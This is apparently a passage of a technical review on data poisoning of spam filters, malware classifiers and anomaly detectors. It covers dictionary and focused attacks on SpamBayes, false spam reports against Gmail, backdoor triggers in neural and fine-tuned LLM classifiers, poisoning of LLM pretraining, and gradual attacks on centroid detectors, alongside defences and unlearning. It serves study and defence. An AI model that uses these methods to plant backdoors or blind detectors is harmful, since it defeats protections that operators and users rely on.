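# Data poisoning of spam filters, malware classifiers and anomaly detectors, and whether unlearning restores their detection rates

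## How detectors learn, and how attackers reach their training data

Data poisoning means placing crafted or mislabelled samples in a machine-learning system's training data so that the system learns something other than its operators intended. Spam filters, malware classifiers and anomaly detectors (which learn normal behaviour and flag departures from it) are especially exposed because part of their training data comes from the people they are meant to stop. A spam filter, for example, has to learn from mail that spammers wrote. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on a spam filter followed in 2008.

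A trained model keeps what it learned from a poisoned sample after the attack stops, even if an operator deletes the sample from the archive. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao and Yang used the name "machine unlearning" for reverting a sample's effects on a trained system. Their motives included privacy and security. They argued that a detector that has learned from injected data must forget that data to become secure again.

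### Feature selection, training, prediction

Cao and Yang describe a typical security detector as a sequence of three stages. The first is feature selection. A feature is a property that software can read from a sample, such as a word in an email, a string in a script or a field in a packet header, and the detector needs a small set of features that separate malicious samples from benign ones. Designers pick the set by hand or let an algorithm score the candidates. One common score, the chi-squared test, needs only four counts for each feature: malicious samples with and without it, and benign samples with and without it. A word that appears in 300 of 1,000 spam messages scores well if it appears in only 10 of 1,000 legitimate ones, but is useless if it appears in 300 of them.

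In the second stage, training, the system converts each sample into a list of feature values, and a learning algorithm uses these lists and their malicious or benign labels to produce a compact model. In the third stage, prediction, the system extracts the same features from an unknown sample, and the model classifies it. Not every detector has all three stages, and some work without labels.

Poisoned data enters before the first stage, so it can change which features the detector uses as well as how heavily the model weights them. A repair that corrects the model but keeps the old feature set is therefore incomplete.

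Most spam filters and malware classifiers are two-class classifiers, which learn from samples of both classes and draw a boundary between them. An anomaly detector models a single class, usually normal behaviour, and judges a new sample by its distance from that class. PJScan, an open-source detector of malicious PDF files that Cao and Yang tested, also models a single class, but learns only from malicious files.

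An attacker can harm a two-class classifier with a wrongly labelled sample, or with a correctly labelled one whose content is misleading. A one-class model has no labels to falsify. It treats everything in its training set as a member of the class, so the attacker only needs to get samples into that set. Samples planted near the edge of the class enlarge the region the model accepts. If the class is normal behaviour, the larger region lets attacks through. In a detector built like PJScan, which models malicious files, it would make the detector flag harmless ones.

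### The two error rates

Two numbers describe how well a detector works, and poisoning can damage either. Take an invented test of 1,000 samples, of which 200 are malicious:

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious sample | 190 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Benign sample | 8 (false positives) | 792 (true negatives) | 800 |

The detection rate, also known as the true positive rate or recall, is the share of malicious samples that the detector flags, here 190 of 200, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of benign samples that it wrongly flags, here 8 of 800, or 1%. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for them. If poisoning cut the detection rate in this example to 50%, accuracy would fall only from 98.2% to 89.2%,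 because most samples are benign and the detector still classifies 99% of those correctly.

Attacks usually make up a much smaller share of real traffic. With 100 attacks among 100,000 events, the same two rates produce 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. An attacker who wants operators to lose patience with a detector therefore doesn't have to raise its false positive rate much.

### Routes into the training data

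How an attacker can poison a training set depends on whether they control a sample's content, its label, or both. In NIST's taxonomy, "label limit" means that the attacker does not control the labels, and "clean-label" poisoning is poisoning under that constraint.

Spam traps and honeypots give attackers the most straightforward route to a detector's training data. A spam trap is an email address that no real person uses. A honeypot is a machine that defenders set out for intruders to attack, and a honeynet is a network of such machines. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact either, so operators label whatever arrives as malicious and train on it. The attacker cannot choose the label, but knows it in advance and controls the content. Mail to a spam trap can contain words common in ordinary correspondence, which the filter then learns to treat as signs of spam, raising its false positives.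 Cao and Yang also recount the 2006 attack by Perdisci and colleagues, who sent many packets containing the same random strings into a honeynet. The detector came to rely on those strings and missed truly malicious packets that lacked them.

User reports give attackers a second route to the training data, because many mail systems learn from the messages that recipients mark as spam or legitimate. An outsider who only sends mail controls the content but has to guess the label, which is easy when the message really is spam. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks on SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, in which the attacker writes the body of an email but not its headers, and the filter always trains on it as spam. Labelling messages by hand does not prevent these attacks, because a careful user will correctly mark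 the attack mail as spam. Training only on the filter's mistakes may not help either, because an attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong.

An attacker who also has accounts on the receiving side can both send messages and report on them, and so controls their content and their labels. Nelson and colleagues thought that attack mail labelled as ham (legitimate email) could enable more powerful attacks that put spam in the inbox.

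An attacker who signs up as a paid crowd worker to sort emails can choose the labels but not the content of the emails, and whoever administers the labelling site can do the same on a larger scale. Cao and Yang cite an earlier experiment in which mislabelling 3% of the training data significantly reduced detection. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, gave careful hand labelling as a case in which a defender can sometimes safely assume that the attacker does not choose the labels, but that assumption depends on the labellers being trustworthy.

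Attackers can reach a malware classifier's training data through shared feeds. Security companies and researchers pool suspicious files on platforms such as VirusTotal, which accept submissions from the public. The submitter controls the file but not the label, which comes from elsewhere, such as antivirus signatures. Vassilev and colleagues use this as their example of a realistic clean-label setting. They also cite an incident from the catalogue of attacks kept by the research organisation MITRE, in which someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular sharing platform to make the service misclassify that family.

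The remaining route, and the widest, is periodic retraining on live traffic. Many learning methods assume that a detector's training data and the data it later processes come from the same distribution. Spam and network traffic change too quickly for this assumption to hold, so operators keep retraining. Nelson and colleagues studied a scenario in which an organisation retrains its spam filter about once a week on all the mail its members have received, so anything an attacker sends them becomes training data.

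The sender of network traffic controls most of the content that an anomaly detector learns from, though routers may alter packets and their timing on the way, as Barreno and colleagues point out. The traffic has no explicit labels, so if the operator assumes that all traffic in the training period is normal, the attacker's packets count as normal too. Detectors in industrial plants have the same weakness. Operators retrain them on data from the running plant because sensor signals drift over time. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which an intruder imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during this period, so that the detector later misses a real attack.

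Continuous updating also made possible the real incidents that the NIST taxonomy lists. Around 2016, attackers made several large attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter, sending millions of emails so that other malicious mail would get through. Few cases are documented, and Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world because it requires some control over the training process. Most of what researchers know about its effects comes from experiments in which they poison the training data themselves and vary the poison fraction, the share of training samples that are poisoned.

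### Classifying the attacks

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems along three axes. The first, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which exploit errors the model already makes. The second, security violation, separates integrity attacks, which get malicious samples past the detector as false negatives, from availability attacks, which make the system unusable, typically by causing false positives. The third, specificity, runs from targeted attacks on one sample to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class of samples. Taking the two ends of each axis gives eight kinds of attack.

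Their example of a causative integrity attack is a spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign, the spammer sends harmless mail that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only looks at which words occur cannot tell the two apart, so if it learns that the harmless message is legitimate, it will tend to let the spam through. The plan's weakness is that the filter has to retrain on the harmless version before the campaign starts.

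NIST's 2025 edition uses different terms for much of this. In place of influence, it classifies attacks by timing, with poisoning as a training-time attack and evasion as a deployment-time attack. It calls the violations "availability breakdown" and "integrity violation", and adds a third, "privacy compromise", for attacks that extract information about the model or its training data. Specificity is no longer a separate axis, but the names of the attacks still reflect it. Availability poisoning degrades a model on all samples, while targeted poisoning changes its output on a few chosen samples. Backdoor poisoning makes the model misclassify any input that contains a particular pattern, the trigger. It requires more of the attacker than the other two, because they must put the trigger in the training data and then in the malicious sample they want to get through.

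The two vocabularies do not match exactly. Nelson and colleagues describe an attack that stops a company from receiving a competitor's bid by email. On the older scheme this is a targeted availability attack, since the harm is a false positive, but NIST files targeted poisoning under integrity. Conversely, the NIST taxonomy discusses the attack on industrial detectors under availability poisoning, although it lets real attacks go unnoticed, which Barreno and colleagues would count as an integrity violation. The older sense is more practical for measuring damage and recovery, because operators can look for availability attacks in the false positive rate and integrity attacks in the detection rate.

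Evasion also lowers detection rates, so a fall alone is not evidence of poisoning. An evasion attacker changes the sample without changing the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Among these, the researchers identified 100 that attackers had altered to fool the detector, by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring images. Nobody had tampered with the training data, so there was nothing to remove from it. Adversarial training, one of the more promising defences against evasion, adds altered samples to the training data with their correct labels.

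### Taking the poison out again

Removing the influence of poisoned training samples is a sensible response to poisoning. An operator who has a deletion set, meaning the training samples whose influence should be removed, can do this in three ways. Retraining from scratch discards the model and trains a new one, called the retrained reference, on the remaining data. Exact unlearning updates the existing system to produce either that reference or another model that retraining could have produced. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model's parameters to bring it close to the reference, without guaranteeing that the two are equal.

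The phrase "could have produced" is needed because many learning algorithms involve chance, so two training runs on identical data can produce different models. Usage of "exact unlearning" also varies slightly. NIST counts retraining itself as exact unlearning, while *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to methods that typically still retrain but limit the data involved. Alternatives to full retraining are meant to save time. Cao and Yang reported that one detector of malicious JavaScript needed more than a day to retrain, and a poisoned detector remains vulnerable until retraining finishes.

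Cao and Yang judge unlearning by its completeness, the share of test samples on which the unlearned system and the retrained one give the same answer. A mistake that both systems make does not lower this score, so an unlearning method can reach 100% and still produce a poor detector if retraining would have done the same.

Removing the poison may not return the detection rate to its earlier level, even when the removal works as designed. The deletion set may miss some of the poisoned samples or include good ones that the detector needed, and the traffic may have changed since the attack began. An operator can recognise a return to the earlier rate only if someone measured that rate before the poison went in.

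## Poisoning spam filters

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that then had more than 700,000 downloads. It is still the easiest detector for following a poisoning attack, because its whole model is a list of word counts and a reader can check the effect of a poisoned email by hand. BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin use much the same method, although the learned score is only one part of SpamAssassin's filtering.

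### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits the header and body of each email into tokens, which are mostly words. Training consists of counting how many spam emails and how many ham emails contain each token. From these counts the filter gives every token a raw score between 0 (a sign of ham) and 1 (a sign of spam):

raw score = a / (a + b)

Here a is the share of spam emails that contain the token, and b is the share of ham emails that contain it. Suppose a training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham emails, and a word occurs in 5 of the spam and 100 of the ham. Then a is 0.1%, b is 2%, and the raw score is 0.1 / 2.1, or about 0.048. The word is strong evidence that a message is legitimate.

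Raw scores are unreliable for rare words. A word that has occurred in one spam email and no ham would get a raw score of 1 on the strength of a single message. SpamBayes therefore smooths each score by pulling it towards a prior belief:

smoothed score = (s × x + N × raw score) / (s + N)

N is the number of training emails that contain the token, x is the score the filter assumes before it has any evidence, and s sets how much weight that assumption gets. With x at 0.5 and s at 1, values that keep the arithmetic simple, the word from the single spam email gets a smoothed score of 0.75 instead of 1. The word from the first example appears in 105 training emails, so smoothing raises its score only from 0.048 to 0.052.

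To classify a new message, SpamBayes selects at most 150 of its tokens, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any token that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It then combines the selected scores with Fisher's method, a statistical technique for pooling the results of independent tests:

H = 1 − C(−2 × the sum of ln f)

S = 1 − C(−2 × the sum of ln(1 − f))

message score = (1 + H − S) / 2

In these formulas, f is the smoothed score of each selected token, and C is the cumulative chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per token. H is close to 1 when the tokens look like spam, and S is close to 1 when they look like ham. A message full of spam words therefore scores close to 1, and one full of ham words scores close to 0. If five tokens score 0.05 and five score 0.95, H and S are equal and the message scores exactly 0.5.

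By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if it scores 0.15 or less, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Some mail programs move unsure messages to a separate folder, while others leave them in the inbox. Either way, users have to look through these messages themselves, so the filter is less useful when there are many of them.

### What poisoned emails do to a word

Suppose an attacker gets 101 emails containing the example word into the training set, and the filter learns them all as spam. The word now occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam emails and still in 100 of 5,000 ham emails. Its raw score rises from 0.048 to about 0.51, which is within the range that SpamBayes ignores, so the word no longer counts as evidence that a message is legitimate.

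The same 101 emails have very different effects on common and rare words. The three words below all start with the same raw score, because each occurs in 20 times as many ham emails as spam emails:

| Ham emails with the word | Spam emails with the word | Raw score before | Raw score after 101 attack emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.048 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.048 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.83 |

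The attack turns the rarest word into a sign of spam, but the most common word remains a sign of ham. A word that had never occurred in the training mail before the attack would get a raw score of 1, because the attack emails would be the only evidence about it. Ham that relies on unusual words, such as names, jargon or slang, is therefore the easiest to push over the threshold.

These changes raise false positives because the attacker fills the attack emails with words that occur in legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues found that the attacks had only a marginal effect on spam, which already scored high. The spammer still benefits if the victim gets tired of searching for lost mail and turns the filter off.

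### Dictionary attacks

The idea that spammers could poison statistical filters predated these experiments, but people disagreed about whether it worked. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, examined claims by companies that sold competing products. One of them, Postini, claimed that adding legitimate-seeming words to spam helps it get past the filter, and that correcting the filter's mistake then leads to false positives. Getting past the filter is evasion, but the false positives would result from poisoning, because each correction trains the filter to treat good words as signs of spam.

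Nelson and colleagues tested what they called a dictionary attack. The attacker sends emails that contain an entire dictionary, so that training raises the spam score of nearly every word the victim might receive. They reasoned that an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best by including every possible word, because in SpamBayes, adding one word to an attack email does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message.

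The researchers took their messages from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a collection of 92,189 emails whose legitimate mail comes from the archive of the energy company Enron. The main experiments used 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and ten-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the data into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating until each part has served as the test set. The researchers varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 10% and left the headers of the attack emails empty.

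The attack was tested with three word lists. The first simulated the ideal attack by including every possible word, and it quickly made the filter label all ham as spam. The second was the 98,568-word dictionary of the Aspell spell checker, and the third was the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet newsgroup posts. The Usenet list was shorter than Aspell's but did considerably more damage because it contained misspellings and slang found in real messages. With 101 attack emails, a poison fraction of 1%, it made the filter misclassify 36% of ham.

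Nelson and colleagues concluded that most users would gain nothing from a filter in this state. They did not specify whether the 36% includes ham marked unsure, but they considered marking ham unsure nearly as bad as a false positive.

The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests, because each attack email held tens of thousands of words. At 2% of messages, the Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire clean dataset, and the Aspell emails about 7 times as many. By the same ratio, the 101 Usenet emails in the 1% attack would account for roughly three quarters of all the tokens in the training set. Discarding implausibly long emails would have stopped this version of the attack.

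Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that an attack with fewer tokens would probably be harder to detect, and thought attackers could adapt to checks on length or word distribution, but they did not test this. Shorter emails would weaken the attack somewhat. If the same 101 emails each contained a tenth of the dictionary, the example word would appear in only about ten of them, and its raw score would reach 0.13 instead of 0.51.

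### Focused attacks

An attacker who wants to block a particular message needs far fewer words. In a focused attack, the attacker sends emails containing words they expect in that message. If the message is a competitor's bid for a contract, these might be the names of the competitor's products and employees. The rest of the victim's mail is largely unaffected, so the victim has little reason to suspect the filter.

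Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and repeated the attack separately for each. To simulate incomplete knowledge, they let the attacker guess each word of the target correctly with a fixed probability. With 300 attack emails and a 30% chance of guessing each word, the filter's classification changed for 12 of the 20 targets (60%). In another test, they set the probability at 50% and varied the number of attack emails, and 100 were enough to get the target misclassified 32% of the time.

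The attack works with so little knowledge because the scores of guessed words can rise much more than the scores of omitted words fall. If the example word is missing from 101 attack emails, its raw score falls only from 0.048 to 0.047, because the number of spam emails has grown slightly.

The paper describes the 300 attack emails as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. Its introduction reports that a well-informed focused attack removed the target from the inbox 90% of the time. Later papers sometimes give 90% instead of 36% for the dictionary attack at a poison fraction of 1%, perhaps because the two results appear in the same sentence.

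Focused attacks are also harder to detect. RONI, a test that Nelson and colleagues proposed for screening training emails, identified every dictionary attack email in a small trial but could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam.

### Moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that leaves the poison in the training set. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham, so spam may still score higher than ham. If it does, the filter could recover by replacing its fixed thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9 with new ones.

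Their dynamic threshold defence splits the training set in half. The filter trains on one half and scores the messages in the other, whose labels it already has. For any candidate threshold t, the defence counts the spam emails that score below t and the ham emails that score above it. It then computes

g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + ham above t)

When g is low, little spam falls below the threshold compared with the ham above it, which suits the boundary between ham and unsure. A high value suits the boundary between unsure and spam. The researchers set the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where it is 0.95, and also tried 0.10 and 0.90.

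With the defence, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam during the dictionary attack, and it marked only a moderate amount as unsure. However, it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even at a poison fraction of 1%.

The value of this result depends on where unsure mail goes. If it stays in the inbox, the false positive rate is very low, but the detection rate is close to zero. If it goes to a separate folder, the user has to search through the spam there for legitimate messages. The attack had damaged the filter's ability to separate spam from legitimate mail, and new thresholds could not restore it.

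### Ham-labelled poison and the attempts on Gmail

Poison that the filter learns as ham has the opposite effect. A word typical of spam might occur in 100 of 5,000 spam emails and 5 of 5,000 ham emails, giving it a raw score of about 0.95. If 101 emails containing the word enter the training set as ham, its score drops to 0.49 and the filter stops using it. If an attacker does this to enough words, spam reaches the inbox and the detection rate falls.

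Nelson and colleagues did not test this case, but other researchers have studied it. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites work in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate significantly reduced a filter's detection accuracy.

Attackers can supply false labels through user reports. According to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, Google receives a copy of every email that a user reports as spam and may analyse it, and Gmail gets better at identifying similar mail as users report more spam. Users can also mark a message as not spam.

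Bursztein (2018), writing from inside Google, described in *Attacks against machine learning* how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. These may be different from the Gmail attacks in the NIST taxonomy, which dates those to around 2016.

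Bursztein's account is valuable because it describes attacks on a filter in daily use, but it doesn't show how much damage they did. He calls them attempts and gives no figures for the spam that got through or for Gmail's detection rate before and after. Gmail also combined several systems, including a sender reputation system, a large linear classifier and a deep learning classifier, so poisoning one of them would not necessarily have changed the final classification.

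He also warned that attackers could use reports to harm legitimate senders, which he called feedback weaponization. His example comes from app stores, where users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for the CNN app in 2017. In a mail system, the equivalent would be reporting a competitor's legitimate emails as spam. The result would resemble a focused attack, except that the competitor would write the emails and the attacker would supply only the labels.

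Bursztein recommended three precautions against skewed training data. The first is to limit how much any user or internet address can contribute, either with a cap or by giving less weight to each further report. The second is to run the newly trained classifier alongside the previous one on the same traffic and compare their verdicts before the new one affects users. The third is to keep a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal messages, which every new classifier must classify correctly before launch. Testing on this dataset would reveal the broad damage of a dictionary attack but would probably miss a focused attack, since the target message is unlikely to be in it.

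### Backdoors in neural filters

A backdoor can pass the same kind of test, because it affects only messages that contain the trigger. Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023), in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, planted one in a filter built on an LSTM, a neural network that processes the words of a message in order. Their dataset, a public collection of mail from the SpamAssassin project, contained 1,045 spam and 4,031 ham emails after they removed empty ones. The trigger was a short quotation at the end of the email, like those many people add below their signature.

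The researchers added the quotation to 10% of the spam in the training set and relabeled those emails as ham. They changed about 73 emails, or 2% of all training samples. They ran five trials with each of two quotations. Nearly all spam containing the quotation then got past the filter, while they report that the filter still handled ordinary mail satisfactorily.

Filters trained on clean data also let through 12% of spam with one quotation and 25% with the other. Harmless text at the end of a message evidently helps spam get through slightly more often, even if the text was not in the training data. Poisoning accounts for the rise from those rates to nearly 100%.

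This attacker had much more power than the one Nelson and colleagues assumed. Roychoudhury and Veldanda had in mind a small business that gets its filter, or its training data, from an untrustworthy supplier who can change content and labels at will. They considered the attack less relevant to companies such as Google and Microsoft, which train their own filters. They also said the earlier defences stopped the 2008 attack every time, but only RONI did so, and only against the dictionary emails in its small trial.

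Later work showed that backdoors in text classifiers do not require false labels. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) describes clean-label attacks in which the trigger is a particular writing style. Accuracy on clean text stayed around 90% as the poison fraction varied from 0.5% to 10%, so measuring it would not have revealed the attack.

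Success depended heavily on the dataset. On IMDB film reviews, the trigger worked almost every time once the poison fraction reached 1% or 2%. On a hate speech dataset, it never worked at 0.5% and worked about 60% of the time at 10%. None of these datasets contained email. If the result carried over to spam filters, an attacker could plant a backdoor using only harmless messages in the trigger style.

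### Filters built on language models

An operator can use a language model as a spam filter either by fine-tuning it, that is, continuing its training on labelled mail, or by giving it written instructions for judging each message. An attacker can poison the mail used for fine-tuning, just as with SpamBayes.

Some work on "data poisoning" of spam filters uses no poisoned data. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) fine-tuned two older language models, GPT-2 and BERT, on three collections of emails and text messages. To simulate poisoning, they trained a filter on one collection and tested it on another. They inserted nothing into the training data, so the test measures how well a filter copes with unfamiliar messages, which is a separate but real problem.

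The filters processed at most 32 tokens of each message. A dictionary email would lose nearly all of its words, so the attack on SpamBayes does not transfer directly.

Much of the other recent work concerns evasion. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026), a study of filters for phishing by text message, tested five types of model on altered messages. According to the paper, researchers in this field rarely treat resistance to attack as a main criterion and usually train and test on clean text.

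Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, did poison the training data of a language-model detector, though it sorted security alerts rather than mail. They fine-tuned two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, to label alerts as benign or malicious. Their clean dataset held 850 benign and 150 malicious alerts, all synthetic. The poison consisted of 100 malicious alerts from a single user, "Alice", labelled benign, which made up 9% of the combined data. They then tested each model on ordinary alerts and on further malicious alerts from Alice:

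| | Llama: accuracy | Llama: Alice's malicious alerts passed | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: Alice's malicious alerts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen interpret this as a perfect backdoor in a model that looks like an improvement. The poisoned models do score far above the untuned ones, so a security team that compared a poisoned model only with an untuned one might well adopt the poisoned model.

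But accuracy is a weak measure here. In a dataset with 85% benign alerts, a model that labelled everything benign would be about 85% accurate and would pass every alert from Alice. The poisoned models were slightly less accurate than that. Without their detection rate on other users' malicious alerts, it is impossible to tell whether they had learned to pass Alice's alerts or had stopped detecting attacks in general. The Qwen result is even weaker evidence, since that model already missed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts after clean training.

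Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack on a language model depends more on the absolute number of poisoned samples than on their share of the training data. In one experiment they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on poisoned samples that taught it to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the number of poisoned samples the attack required. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

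In SpamBayes, by contrast, more clean mail makes the scores of ordinary words harder to shift. With ten times as much clean mail and the example word in the same proportions, 101 attack emails would raise the word's raw score to 0.13, compared with 0.51 in the smaller training set. But if a trigger is a made-up word that occurs only in poisoned emails labelled ham, its raw score is 0 regardless of the amount of clean mail, because no clean message contains it. One such word would rarely outweigh the rest of a spam email in SpamBayes, whereas a neural network can learn to classify an email by its trigger alone.

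An operator who fine-tunes a language model on incoming mail therefore cannot assume that a large training set will dilute poisoned messages enough to prevent a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested a narrow range of behaviours, none of which involved classifying mail, so it remains an open question whether the finding holds for spam filters.

A filter that follows fixed written instructions does not learn from the mail it judges, so attackers cannot poison it by sending emails. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) examines a detector of this kind and considers attackers who can only write emails. They might evade the filter by rephrasing a phishing message, switching languages or hiding commands to the model in the text. To poison it, they would have to tamper with the underlying model's training data.

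Most of that data comes from the public web, and Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred documents may be enough to poison it. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

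A model that produces gibberish whenever the trigger appears would be a poor spam filter for those messages, but it would not necessarily pass a spammer's mail as legitimate. The backdoor would also have to survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it does. In a related experiment, they used a trigger that made the model switch from English to German, and that backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training on clean data.

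Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more likely to keep such backdoors. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors were more likely to persist in large models, though the researchers had not planted them during initial training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies poison that attackers place on ordinary websites through third-party content, and finds that larger models retained less of it after fine-tuning than smaller ones did.

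## Poisoning detectors that learn what is normal

Anomaly detectors usually have no labels to correct them, so many operators use the detector to screen its own training data. They retrain it only on samples it accepted as normal. This keeps out crude poison, because the detector flags blatant attacks sent during the training period.

An attacker can still poison the detector gradually. The detector accepts a sample just inside the boundary of normal behaviour and learns from it, which moves the boundary slightly towards that sample. The next sample can then lie a little further out. After enough repetitions, the detector accepts behaviour that it would have flagged at the start. Researchers call this a "boiling frog" attack, after the tale of a frog that fails to notice slowly heating water. An attacker could move PJScan's model of malicious files in the same way.

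### Moving a centre with a fixed radius

A centroid detector averages its training samples to find a centre and flags any new sample further than a fixed distance r from it, so the region it accepts is a ball of radius r. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how many samples an attacker needs to move that ball. They credit Nelson and Joseph (2006) with the first analysis, which covered detectors that keep every sample they have accepted.

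The calculation assumes that the attacker can add samples but cannot alter or delete any, always knows where the centre is, and sends all the traffic that arrives during the attack. Eavesdropping on the protected server makes it easier to locate the centre, because the attacker then sees roughly the same traffic that the detector learns from.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular attack that lies outside the ball. The most effective sample lies on the line from the centre towards that attack, at distance r from the centre, because the detector would reject anything further out. Let D be the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii.

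Suppose the detector starts with n samples and keeps everything. The first attack sample has a weight of 1/(n + 1) in the new average, so it moves the centre by that fraction of a radius. The second moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack samples,

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for i gives the number of samples the attacker needs:

i ≥ n × (e^D − 1)

Every sample moves the centre less than the one before, because the average covers more and more data. For the same reason, the detector adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes. Operators who need it to keep up can fix the size of the training set at n and discard something whenever a new sample arrives. In the simplest version, the detector discards a notional sample located at the current centre. Each attack sample then has a weight of 1/n and moves the centre by r/n, however many came before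 it:

D = i/n, so i = nD

The table compares the two designs for n = 1,000:

| Distance to move the centre (radii) | Attack samples if the detector keeps everything | Attack samples if each new one replaces the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | about 197 | 180 |
| 1 | about 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 | about 19,100 | 3,000 |

Other ways of discarding samples don't help much. Discarding a random sample gives the same result on average, and Kloft and Laskov consider discarding the oldest one essentially equivalent. Discarding the sample closest to the new one preserves more of the variety in the training set, but in their simulations the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack samples. With many features, it moved even faster than under the simplest rule.

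Few attackers would need to move the centre by three radii, the case in the bottom row of the table where keeping all the data looks like a strong defence. Beyond two radii, the ball no longer overlaps its original position, so the detector would flag all the traffic it used to accept and the operator would surely notice. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of exploit against web servers, using real web requests as normal traffic, and found that the exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. At that range, an attacker needs almost the same number of samples against either design. In a test with 250 training samples and the closest-sample rule, the attacker never had to overwrite more than 35% of the training set.

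### When the attacker controls only part of the traffic

On a busy server, most samples come from legitimate users, and these pull the centre back. Let v be the attacker's share of the traffic, and suppose the legitimate samples still average out at the original centre. An attack sample pushes the centre forward by r/n. A legitimate sample pulls it back by D × r/n on average, so the pull grows as the centre moves away. The two forces balance when v = (1 − v) × D, which gives

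D = v / (1 − v)

Because this formula does not include the number of attack samples, an attacker with 10% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.11 radii on average, no matter how long the attack lasts. Moving it by three radii would take 75%. Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic for the 20 exploits. They simulated the attack for one of the hardest exploits, which had a calculated minimum of 15.2%. The attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

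Rearranging the formula gives the minimum share the attacker needs, which is D / (1 + D). Barreno and colleagues cite a result of the same form for classifiers. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that an attacker who controls ε / (1 + ε) of the training samples can, in general, prevent a learner from reducing its error rate to ε. For an error rate of 5%, that is 4.8% of the samples.

The limit on D holds only while the detector keeps learning from legitimate traffic. As the ball moves, some legitimate samples fall outside it, the detector excludes them from training, and the pull towards the original centre weakens. Kloft and Laskov therefore combined the limit with a check on the false positive rate. If the rate exceeds a set level, the operator stops the updates and restores a safe earlier state. When the attacker supplies 10% of the traffic and the permitted false positive rate is 0.5%, the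 maximum D rises only from 0.111 to 0.117 radii.

The limit also assumes that the average of legitimate traffic stays constant, but operators retrain because it changes. If legitimate traffic drifts towards the attack, retraining on it also shifts the detector's average in the direction the attacker wants.

### Turning the normal directions of a network

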